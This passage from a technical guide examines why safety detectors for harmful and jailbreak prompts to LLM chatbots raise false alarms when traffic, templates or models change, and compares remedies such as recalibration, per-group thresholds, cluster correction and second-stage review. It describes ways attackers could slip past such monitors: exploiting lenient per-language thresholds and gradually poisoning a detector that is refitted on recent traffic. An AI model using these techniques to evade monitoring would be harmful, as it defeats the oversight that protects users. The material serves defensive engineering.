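Besides a product launch, the provider might gain a new group of customers, such as Welsh speakers. Its engineers might change the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each customer's message, for example by adding the customer's tariff. Customers might start pasting in whole contracts instead of typing questions. The provider might also switch to a new version of the language model, which would change the answers and the activations.

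The table shows the likely effects on a detector fitted before the change. The DBSCAN entries apply if the builder compares new messages with stored core points.

| Change | K-means distance | DBSCAN noise | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language or customer group | High for the new messages only | Nearly all the new messages | High for the new messages, apart from blind spots |
| Product launch | Somewhat higher, because the questions partly resemble old ones | The new messages least like old ones | Somewhat higher, because familiar patterns still rebuild well |
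| New prompt template | Higher for every message | Possibly most messages at once | Higher for every message, unless the network can rebuild the change |
| Longer pasted documents | High if length or format affects the features | Most documents, often even after reclustering, because they differ from one another | High for unfamiliar lengths and formats |
| New model version | No change for prompt embeddings; possibly large for answers and activations | Possibly most items, if the detector uses activations | Possibly high for every item, if the detector uses activations |

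Suppose a new template moves every embedding by the same vector δ. For messages that keep the same nearest centre, the average squared k-means distance rises by ‖δ‖², so an average of 1 becomes 1.25 if δ has length 0.5. For PCA or a linear autoencoder, only the part of δ outside the directions that the model keeps adds to the error. With DBSCAN, the distances between the new messages stay the same, so a fresh run would find the old clusters again. But many of the same messages become noise when they are compared with the stored core points.

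The FPR can also rise without any new kind of message, because a single threshold produces very different FPRs in different clusters. Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples on Llama 3 8B. The threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged none in 71 of these clusters and more than half in seven others. Suppose the support chatbot's detector flags 1% of billing questions, which make up 90% of traffic, and 41% of questions about home networks, which make up the other 10%. The overall FPR is 5%. If a power cut raises the share of network questions to 30%, the overall FPR rises to 13%.

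### Small shifts, many more alarms

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and a change in traffic raises their average by δ standard deviations and multiplies their spread by r. A threshold set for an FPR of α then gives

new FPR = 1 − Φ((t − δ) / r), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For α = 5%, t is 1.645. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new average, and 12.6% of harmless messages exceed it.

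| Threshold set for | Average up by 0.5 standard deviations | Average up by 1 standard deviation | Spread 25% wider |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

False alarms rise proportionally more when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies them by about five at a 5% threshold, nine at 1% and eighteen at 0.1%. This is a problem for busy services, which need a strict threshold to keep the number of flags manageable. At a million harmless prompts a day, the shift would raise false alarms at the 1% threshold from 10,000 to 92,000.

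How much a shift in distances raises the false positive rate (FPR) depends on the shape of their distribution. Distances often have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. If the tail is exponential, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies the FPR by about 2.7 at any strict threshold.

Often only part of the traffic changes, and the overall FPR can then be much lower than the FPR for the people affected. Feng and colleagues' detector flagged 98.4% of Swahili conversations at its 1% setting. If those conversations made up 5% of the traffic, the overall FPR would be about 5.9%, but Swahili speakers would trigger 84% of all false alarms.

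### When the model changes underneath the detector

Model updates are a good test of the bell-curve calculation because researchers can score the same prompts before and after. Shire and Kim (2026) did this for 16 public updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from the old model's activations, set the threshold for a 1% FPR, and applied both unchanged to the new model. Probes are supervised, so the results apply to anomaly detectors only by analogy.

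The largest rise in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones about as reliably as before. But scores for both groups had risen relative to the threshold, which also raised the detection rate from 40% to 79%.

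With a 1% threshold, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. With a 5% threshold, it at least doubled in only five. In all ten comparisons where it at least doubled at 1%, the relative rise was smaller at 5%, as expected from the bell curve. For the Mistral update, false alarms rose about 17-fold on average at the 1% threshold and fivefold at 5%.

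Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in the FPR. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to the new average and spread, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. In 57 of 63 comparisons, this matched the actual change in the FPR to within a factor of 1.5. Adjusting only the average matched it as closely in 46. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change only after it has happened.

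Nine of the ten large rises came from updates that started with a base model, which few companies would use for a support chatbot. Among the eight updates to models that already followed instructions, the FPR at least doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. But the researchers formatted the prompts differently for the two kinds of model, so the starting model may not explain the gap. The update that at least doubled the FPR, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, also added a default block of system text to the prompt, and the researchers did not separate the effect of this text from the effect of the new weights.

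A model update can also cause fewer alarms, which is easier to overlook because an operator who watches only the number of flags might take the drop for an improvement. When Mistral's instruction-following model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false positive rate fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of tests, while fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54%. Fine-tuning is therefore the clearer reason to recheck a detector. But none of the 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim had an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more, so a builder who checked only AUROC would have missed every change in the FPR.

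### Tidy prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured their largest mismatch when they set thresholds on one kind of harmless prompt and applied them to another. They calibrated the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a target FPR of 5%. On new Dolly prompts, MTK, the detector that ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, stayed close to that target. The table shows the results for harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

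| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the target. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and model had an FPR above 5%, although one was at just 5.2%. The remaining pair, HiddenDetect on Mistral, had an FPR of 1.6%.

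With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain some of the excess false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this by calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat. This gave a lower false positive rate on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the number. Most of the detectors' false positive rates were also above roughly 9%, the highest rate that chance could plausibly produce.

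Unnoticed attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts could also explain the alarms. The researchers removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, and the results hardly changed. Subtler attacks could remain because WildChat's prompts were labeled harmless automatically, but such attacks would have to be very common to explain alarm rates above 20%.

The main cause was that Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones, which put the threshold too low. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that Dolly also supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference examples, so the calibration prompts were new to the detectors but came from the same source as some of the reference examples. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference examples and still flagged 12–17% of ToxicChat prompts. Real users write less predictable text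 than the people who wrote Dolly's instructions.

A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with a threshold from ToxicChat. A result such as "96.5% at a 5% FPR" from a test on curated prompts therefore needs to be read alongside the FPR on real prompts, which was 23.6% here.

### When new harmless text outscores the attacks

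In the Mistral update, the threshold was in the wrong place, but the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts was still good. Chen and colleagues found a more serious failure, in which the ranking itself broke down. They tested their detectors on harmless text from two sources absent from the reference data. One was HellaSwag, which consists of short everyday scenes with a choice of endings, and the other contains ordinary requests to an AI assistant for help.

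The table gives results for FREQMASK-KM, which scores each item by its distance from the nearest k-means centre on a selected set of features. The last column gives the share of the new harmless items flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar ones.

| Model | AUROC with new harmless items included | New harmless items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% |
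| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% |

On the three models with an AUROC below 0.5, harmless items usually scored higher than unsafe ones, about 73% of the time on Qwen2-1.5B. Familiar harmless items still tended to score lower than unsafe ones, so the new harmless items must have caused the reversal. They made up more than half of the harmless test items, so they had a large effect on the AUROC. If a service received only a few such messages, its overall AUROC would fall less, but the detector would flag the same share of them.

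Adjusting the threshold doesn't help when new harmless messages score higher than most attacks, because any threshold low enough to catch most attacks also flags most of the new messages. Reversing the score doesn't help either, because the detector would then flag the familiar harmless messages.

LEARNEDMASK-LORA, the detector based on reconstruction error, did even worse. Its AUROC ranged from 0.308 to 0.476, below chance on all six models. But on familiar harmless items, it had the best average AUROC of the seven one-class detectors for the larger models. A developer who compared detectors only on familiar data could therefore pick one that fails badly when customers bring up something new.

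The large differences between models are hard to explain. FREQMASK-KM flagged 12% of the new items on GPT-oss and 83% on Qwen3, although its AUROCs on familiar data were similar (0.900 and 0.915). Tests on familiar data therefore would not have shown which models were prone to false alarms. The new items came from only two sources, and the models could rank differently on other subjects.

The new harmless items and the unsafe ones were concentrated in different clusters. On every model, between one and three clusters contained half of the new harmless items, and between two and nine other clusters contained half of the unsafe ones. But the researchers needed labels to find out which clusters held which items. Without labels, the builder would see two groups of unusual messages and couldn't tell which was harmless.

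The scores were also on such different scales that a builder cannot reuse one model's threshold on another. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate was about 19 on Gemma and 2,094 on GPT-oss.

### Changes of subject and changes of format

Chen and colleagues' new sources differed from the reference data in both subject and format, so their test cannot show which mattered more. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested the two separately on supervised detectors of prompt injection. To test a change of subject, it used 250 harmless texts on each of medicine, law, finance and programming. To test a change of format, it altered each of 333 harmless prompts in three ways: wrapping it in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data; surrounding it with padding text; or adding an official-looking instruction at the start.

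The table gives the false positive rates of a simple TF-IDF classifier and of DistilBERT, a small neural language model that the researchers trained for this task.

| Harmless text | TF-IDF | DistilBERT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary test prompts | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Law | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Programming | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Security-related prompts, original format | 40.9% | 47.0% |
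| Security-related prompts, altered format | 79.2% | 78.3% |

A new subject caused few false alarms except in law. The legal texts came from European Court of Human Rights cases, which also have an unusual format, so the format may have caused some of those alarms. DistilBERT's false alarm rate of 25.4% for law is a rough estimate because the rate varied widely across five training runs.

The format figures are much worse partly because the prompts were already difficult. They came from a larger set about topics such as security and system prompts, and the detectors flagged 41–47% of that set in its original format. Changing the format therefore probably less than doubled the rate. A third detector, based on the larger DeBERTa model, went from 38% to 81%, flagging 72% of the prompts in JSON, 80% of the padded ones and 92% of those that began with an instruction. The added instruction may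 have made some prompts genuinely resemble an injection, and nobody independently checked that the prompts had kept their meaning.

Detectors from other organisations showed the same tendency to different degrees. ProtectAI's rate rose from 22% to 45%, while the rate for Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety classifier, rose only from 18% to 22%. Builders should therefore test format changes separately, especially before connecting a detector to tools that return JSON or to a search system that surrounds text with other passages.

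The low rates for medicine, finance and programming probably don't carry over to anomaly detectors. A supervised detector trains on harmless and malicious prompts about many subjects, so it can learn that a prompt's subject is a poor indicator of malice. A one-class detector can't learn this because it trains without malicious examples for comparison. In the tests on text embeddings described earlier, anomaly detectors were good at detecting changes of subject.

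### Supervised detectors fail too

Supervised detectors also raise false alarms when traffic changes, so these failures are not much of an argument against anomaly detection in particular. The linear probe in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues learned from labelled examples, yet with the Dolly threshold it flagged 12–20% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. MTK did worse on three of the four models but slightly better on Llama 3.

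Switching to a supervised detector doesn't remove the need to check the FPR on current traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored the scores of supervised safety classifiers under changes such as paraphrasing and mixing languages. The scores changed enough to trigger a shift alarm in all 800 test streams. For 694 of those streams, a matching stream of unchanged text triggered no alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and on conversations of several turns.

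A linear probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights w, so a shift δ in the activations changes its score by w · δ. A shift at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, however large the shift is. But the squared distance from a centre rises by ‖δ‖² on average, whatever the direction of the shift.

Shire and Kim's measurements show how much the direction of a shift in activations can matter. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 100 steps on two datasets, one of ordinary instructions and one about safety. The average activations moved by similar amounts, about 17 and 22 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a single feature. After the ordinary training, the movement was almost exactly at right angles to the probe's weights, and the FPR was at most 1.4 times its target at any layer tested. After the safety training, the movement was slightly more aligned with the weights,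 and the FPR reached 10.5 times its target at the worst layer.

A detector based on distance would have responded to both. With 4,096 independent features, as in the earlier example, a shift of 17 units would raise the FPR of a distance threshold from 1% to about 84%. Real activations are correlated, which makes ordinary distances vary more, so the rise would probably be smaller. The probe's FPR, by contrast, hardly changed after the same update.

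The two approaches also tend to make mistakes on different text. The supervised detectors in PIDS-Bench had the most trouble with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. In one example from Shire and Kim, a user asks why a phrase telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky in a legal research tool. The TF-IDF classifier gave this prompt a 0.717 probability of being an injection. A builder can anticipate many such cases by writing harmless versions of known attacks.

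An anomaly detector can flag any unfamiliar text, including text that resembles no attack, such as the Swahili conversations. To prevent these false alarms, the builder would have to anticipate every language, subject and format that customers might use, which is much harder than listing the ones that resemble known attacks.

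## Reducing false alarms, and what each remedy costs

Operators usually have to deal with some false alarms after launch. Each remedy below lets some attacks go undetected or takes people's time, and several do both. The remedies start with the one that has the smallest drawbacks.

### Reset the threshold on real traffic

The quickest remedy is to keep the detector unchanged and reset its threshold using recent harmless messages. Someone has to check the sample for attacks first. With 1,000 messages and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. If all ten belong to unnoticed attacks, the new threshold will let similar attacks through.

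Tehabsim and colleagues tried this by replacing thresholds set on Dolly, the curated collection, with thresholds set on about 1,000 real ToxicChat prompts. Across the four models, MTK's false-positive rate (FPR) on other ToxicChat prompts fell from a range of 11.6% to 27.2% to a range of 3.2% to 5.4%, close to the 5% target. The table shows the average share of attacks that each detector caught before and after the change.

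| Detector | Llama 2, before → after | Llama 3, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| MTK | 96.5% → 57.0% | 93.3% → 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% → 70.5% | 88.0% → 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% → 69.7% | 85.6% → 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% → 48.8% | 13.1% → 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% → 25.2% | 28.6% → 23.3% |

The higher detection rates came with far more false alarms. In a million prompts with 100 attacks, MTK on Llama 2 would have raised about 2,400 false alarms per attack caught under the old threshold and about 950 under the new one. Detection also fell unevenly across types of attack. Under the new threshold, it still caught 96% of jailbreaks collected from internet users, but only 3% of harmful requests in Zulu.

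Resetting the threshold can also make a detector stricter. On Mistral, HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts with its old threshold, and the reset raised its detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Public chat logs are a reasonable starting point for setting a new service's threshold until it has traffic of its own. Thresholds set on ToxicChat and WildChat, the two collections of real conversations, worked better on each other's prompts than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

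### Set separate thresholds for separate groups

A single threshold can flag 1% of billing questions and 41% of questions about home networks, as in the earlier example. Giving each group g its own threshold fixes this:

τ_g = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C and x belongs to g}).

Each group then has an FPR of about α, and the overall rate stays near α even when a power cut brings in more network questions. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a general method that gives a separate guarantee for each group. Each guarantee holds only if new messages in the group resemble its calibration messages.

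Language is an obvious way to divide traffic. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a supervised toxicity classifier on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, in eleven languages. These statements typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of the harmless statements in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of the implicit hate speech in French and 25% in Portuguese.

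Separate thresholds could even out these errors but not remove them. The classifier's AUROC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so it barely distinguished hateful statements from harmless ones in either language. Raising the Portuguese threshold would mostly replace false alarms with misses.

Every group needs its own calibration data. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) gives a minimum of 1/α examples per group, where α is the target FPR, and recommends about 100 for a stable threshold. A hundred examples are enough only for loose targets. With 100 calibration messages and a 5% target, the formula from Bates and colleagues gives a 90% chance that the true FPR is between about 2% and 9%. With a 1% target, the range is 0.05% to 3%, so one group's false alarm rate could be sixty times another's by chance.

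For small groups, *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) pulls each group's threshold towards the overall one:

τ′_g = w_g τ_g + (1 − w_g) τ,

where the weight w_g is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for small ones. Suppose the overall threshold is 5, the threshold from 25 Welsh messages is 9, and the weight is 0.2. The Welsh threshold becomes 5.8. This protects the operator from an unlucky sample, but Welsh speakers will keep getting more false alarms until there are enough of their messages.

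Separate thresholds also let attackers choose the most lenient one. To flag only 1% of harmless Swahili conversations, an operator may need a much higher threshold for Swahili than for English. An attacker who writes in Swahili can then get a higher anomaly score without being flagged. If the reference data contain little Swahili, the detector may also have learned too little to tell a strange Swahili message from an ordinary one.

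### Correct the scores within each cluster

Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to rescale the scores within each cluster. On some of their models, new harmless text scored higher than most attacks, so no single threshold worked. Rescaling each cluster differently can help because it can change the order of the items, while rescaling every score in the same way leaves the order unchanged.

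The corrected score of an item x in cluster c is

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c,

and the estimated probability that the item is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x))). Suppose a question about roaming and a jailbreak both have an anomaly score of 10, but fall in different clusters. With a = 0.2 and b = −4 in the first cluster, the question gets a corrected score of −2, or a 12% probability of being unsafe. With a = 0.2 and b = 1 in the second, the jailbreak gets 3, or 95%.

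The fitting takes three steps:

1. People label 1% of the unsafe items and 1% of the harmless items from new sources. Half of the familiar safe items join them. Each item gets a weight that makes up for how thinly its kind was sampled, so a labelled unsafe item counts 100 times and a familiar safe item twice.
2. A logistic regression on all these items together gives one overall pair of values, a₀ and b₀.
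3. Each cluster then fits its own pair, with a penalty for moving away from the overall one. A cluster with many labelled items can move far, and a cluster with none keeps a₀ and b₀.

The value of a_c can be negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe items lie closer to the centre than safe ones. The fitting leaves the detector unchanged and needs no GPU.

The table shows the results for FREQMASK-KM, the k-means detector, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe items.

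| Model | New harmless items flagged, before → after | Unsafe items caught, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% → 1.2% | 5.1% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% → 4.1% | 29.5% → 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% → 2.6% | 0.4% → 68.1% |

The detection rates before correction are lower than those given earlier for the same detector, apparently because they pool all the unsafe items, while the earlier rates are averages that weight three benchmarks equally. Across the six models, AUROC rose from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.986. LEARNEDMASK-LORA, the detector based on reconstruction error, reached 0.976–0.990.

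The correction worked because the two kinds of unusual text fell into different clusters, so lowering the scores in one kind's clusters did little harm in the other's. It also requires a score that is somewhat informative within each cluster. CVDD, an older detector, still flagged 83% of the new harmless items on Gemma after the same correction.

With this remedy, the detector needs examples of attacks, which the whole approach was meant to avoid. One per cent comes to about 3,100 unsafe items and 540 new harmless ones. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, an operator would have to search 31 million messages to find 3,100 attacks. In practice, most of the labelled attacks would come from public collections, so they would be known attacks. Much smaller samples did help. With about ten labelled unsafe items, FREQMASK-KM's AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892.

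The test was also easier than real use because the harmless items in both the labelled and test sets came from the same two new sources, and the unsafe items in both sets came from the same benchmarks. The results show that an operator can correct the detector for a new kind of traffic after labelling some of it, but not how the corrected detector would handle the next new kind.

### Refit the detector on recent traffic

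An operator can also retrain the detector on last month's messages so that roaming questions count as normal. But everything else in those messages will then count as normal too, including any attacks that nobody noticed.

An attacker can exploit this. Suppose the reference data are 1,000 messages, and the detector flags anything more than 1 unit from their average. The attacker sends a message just inside the boundary, which replaces an old message near the average when the detector is refitted. This moves the average by about 0.001 units. After 500 such messages, the average has moved by half a unit, and an attack that was originally 1.5 units away is no longer flagged. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studied such attacks on network traffic and concluded that the detector is generally not secure if the attacker fully controls the new data.

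Refitting the detector only on messages it didn't flag would keep the most obvious attacks out of the training data. It would also exclude the harmless messages that caused false alarms, so the detector would never learn to accept them. The operator therefore has to review flagged messages and add back the harmless ones.

Supervised detectors that learn from their own decisions face a similar danger. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, warns that an attacker who plants samples in the unlabelled data can make a detector reinforce its own mistakes. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) reduced such errors in another malware detector by discarding the detector's own low-confidence labels and samples far from others of their class. This improved label accuracy by 14% on average and kept more than 55% of the samples. For a chatbot, though, the discarded items could well include the new kinds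 of message the operator wanted the detector to learn.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a jailbreak detector can keep up with changing attacks by learning from its own labels. The dataset spans February to December 2023 and has about 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and 3,900 jailbreaks.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues drew ten templates for each day, some in proportion to their total votes and others in proportion to how fast they were gaining votes. They also added 900 hand-checked jailbreaks from online forums, and inserted a different harmful request into nearly every template.

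The detector is a supervised classifier based on a small Llama 3 model. It is first trained on one month of human-labeled prompts. Each week after that, it labels the new prompts, adds them to its training data as if the labels were correct, and is retrained. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught without retraining, with retraining on its own labels, and with retraining on human labels for every prompt.

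| Initial labels and retraining | FPR | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One month, weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

When the detector started with a month of human labels, its own labels worked as well as human ones. When it started with only a week, its own labels were much less useful, and at a 1% FPR it did worse than with no retraining. Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. This lowered detection at a 1% FPR from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the rate with no retraining.

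The good results depend on slow change, and the dataset probably makes change look slower than it is. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 76 templates, so templates from the detector's training data keep reappearing. About one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so the detector has far more attacks to train on than it would with ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Because the comparison holds the FPR fixed, it measures how retraining affects missed attacks, not whether retraining prevents false alarms when harmless traffic changes.

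### Testing whether a suspicious prompt works

For attacks that look nothing like earlier ones, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that needs no training. It checks whether a prompt works as a jailbreak:

1. If a moderation service judges the chatbot's answer harmful, the monitor examines the prompt. It ignores all other prompts.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it and replaces the request with a blank.
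3. The monitor fills the blank with ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to another language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

The monitor flagged 1% of harmless prompts and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. It was worse than the retrained classifier on the main dataset, but much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from that dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of GCG attacks and 51% of AutoDAN attacks, while the classifier caught 14% and 10%.

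This design avoids the main weakness of anomaly detection because the monitor does not measure how unusual a prompt is. A harmless question in Welsh would trigger it only if the moderation service misjudged the answer and the later test also failed. Its false alarms had other causes, such as harmless prompts containing words like "wound" and harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak.

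Each suspicious prompt requires more than ten extra calls to language models, and the monitor starts only after the chatbot has answered, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for people to study than to blocking them. Piet and colleagues also calculated that letting the monitor check everything the classifier had passed raised detection from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%.

### Change the reference examples

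If raising the threshold makes a detector miss attacks, an operator may try to catch them again by changing the reference examples to which the detector compares each message. Adding harmless messages of a new kind lowers the scores of similar messages, and adding harmless messages that resemble attacks can lower the scores of messages with suspicious formatting. Detectors such as MTK also use harmful reference examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of changing them.

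MTK had missed nearly all the suffix-based SAA attacks on Llama 3. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test set, refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. The table gives averages over three versions of the reference set.

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
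|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, MTK missed almost every SAA attack before the change and caught all of them after it, but its detection rate on the other attack families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, MTK caught fewer attacks of every kind on average after the change.

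As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful requests. On Llama 2, this lowered detection of the other families to 55.5%, so the similar loss in the table probably has little to do with SAA. On Mistral, the control lowered detection only to 41.7%, so most of the drop to 9.5% comes from the SAA-like examples.

MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% when only the random set of reference examples changed and the test prompts and isolation forest stayed the same. An operator should therefore test several random reference sets and, after every change to the detector, check which known attacks it now misses. This requires labelled examples from every known attack family.

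### Send flags to a second check

The remaining option is to accept the false alarms and have someone or something check them. The daily review time in hours is

N × F × t / 3,600,

where N is the number of harmless messages, F is the FPR and t is the number of seconds each flag takes. Suppose the support chatbot receives 200,000 messages a day, its detector has an FPR of 1%, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per flag. The 2,000 false alarms take almost 17 hours, about two full-time jobs. If a product launch raises the FPR to 5%, they take 83 hours.

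A language model can check the flags before reviewers do. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms, reviewers have 200 left, which take 1 hour 40 minutes to check. But the model can also dismiss real attacks. If the day's traffic includes 20 attacks, the detector catches 16, and the model correctly passes on 85% of those, reviewers see only about 14. LumiMAS's second stage similarly cut false alarms from 28% to 10% but lowered detection from 76% to 68%.

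*Agentic Security* (2026) covers the general case, in which the two checks make independent mistakes. Their detection rates then multiply, and so do their FPRs. With detection rates of 90% and 85%, FPRs of 30% and 10%, and one attack in 20 items, adding the second check raises precision from 14% to 57% but lowers detection from 90% to 76.5%. With one attack in 10,000 items, the same two checks would have a precision of 0.25%.

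Two checks often don't fail independently. *Agentic Security* points out that checks based on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, even if they are prompted differently. A second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. For example, if the detector measures how unusual a prompt is, the second check can judge whether the chatbot's answer is harmful.

The operator also has to decide which messages get the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds with a supervised probe and sends a message to a language model only if its score falls between them. Moving the thresholds closer together means fewer messages are sent. Skipping the second check above the upper threshold suits a probe, because the messages it scores highest are likely to be attacks. An anomaly detector may give its highest scores to a pasted spreadsheet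 or a question in Welsh, so everything above the lower threshold should get the second check.

Screening inputs with a low-compute detector can also keep attacks from reaching a better one. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on web requests. A set of rules built without attack data gave each request an anomaly score and forwarded the top 20% to a model called Jev, which decided which ones needed a closer look. The combination caught at least 89% of each attack family held out of Jev's training, and the rules kept 80% of the harmless traffic from reaching Jev. But the combination caught only 73% of recent real-world exploits, while Jev alone caught 98%. It caught only 29% of the exploits that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, as they did most harmless requests.

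*Escalate or Close* also shows when the closer look becomes the main expense. If 5% of harmless requests get a closer look, those looks cost more in total than running Jev on every request once each look costs more than $0.0005. That threshold rises to $0.003 at 1% and $0.03 at 0.1%. A reviewer who earns $20 an hour and spends ten seconds on each flag costs almost $0.06 per flag, so human review would be the larger expense even at 0.1%.

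### A routine for telling new customers from attackers

An operator who looks only at the total number of flags won't know which remedy to use, or when. A short routine can help:

1. Every day, record the share of messages flagged in each segment, such as language, product, prompt template and model version.
2. Review the flagged messages, along with a small random sample of the unflagged ones.
3. When a segment's rate jumps, cluster its flagged messages and read several from each large cluster.
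4. Record whether each cluster is harmless, and choose the remedy accordingly.

Some differences between segments are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per language, the gap between the best and worst language averaged 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 it was still 4.6. They estimate that it takes about 200 cases per language to reliably detect one language whose error rate is ten points higher, and about 800 per language if the difference is five points. For small segments, an operator may have to combine several days of data before reacting.

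The random sample is necessary because the flagged messages don't include the attacks that the detector missed. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) has people label every flagged item and a small random fraction p of the unflagged ones. Each missed item they find counts as 1/p missed items. If reviewers check 1% of the unflagged messages and find two attacks, the detector probably missed about 200. If they also found 50 attacks among the flagged messages, the detector caught 50 of about 250, or about 20%.

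*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the same kind of sample to keep adjusting both the detector and its threshold. It guarantees a limit on the share of unusual items that get through, not on the number of false alarms. The guarantee holds while the kind of unusual item stays the same, but the share can exceed the limit for a while after the kind changes.

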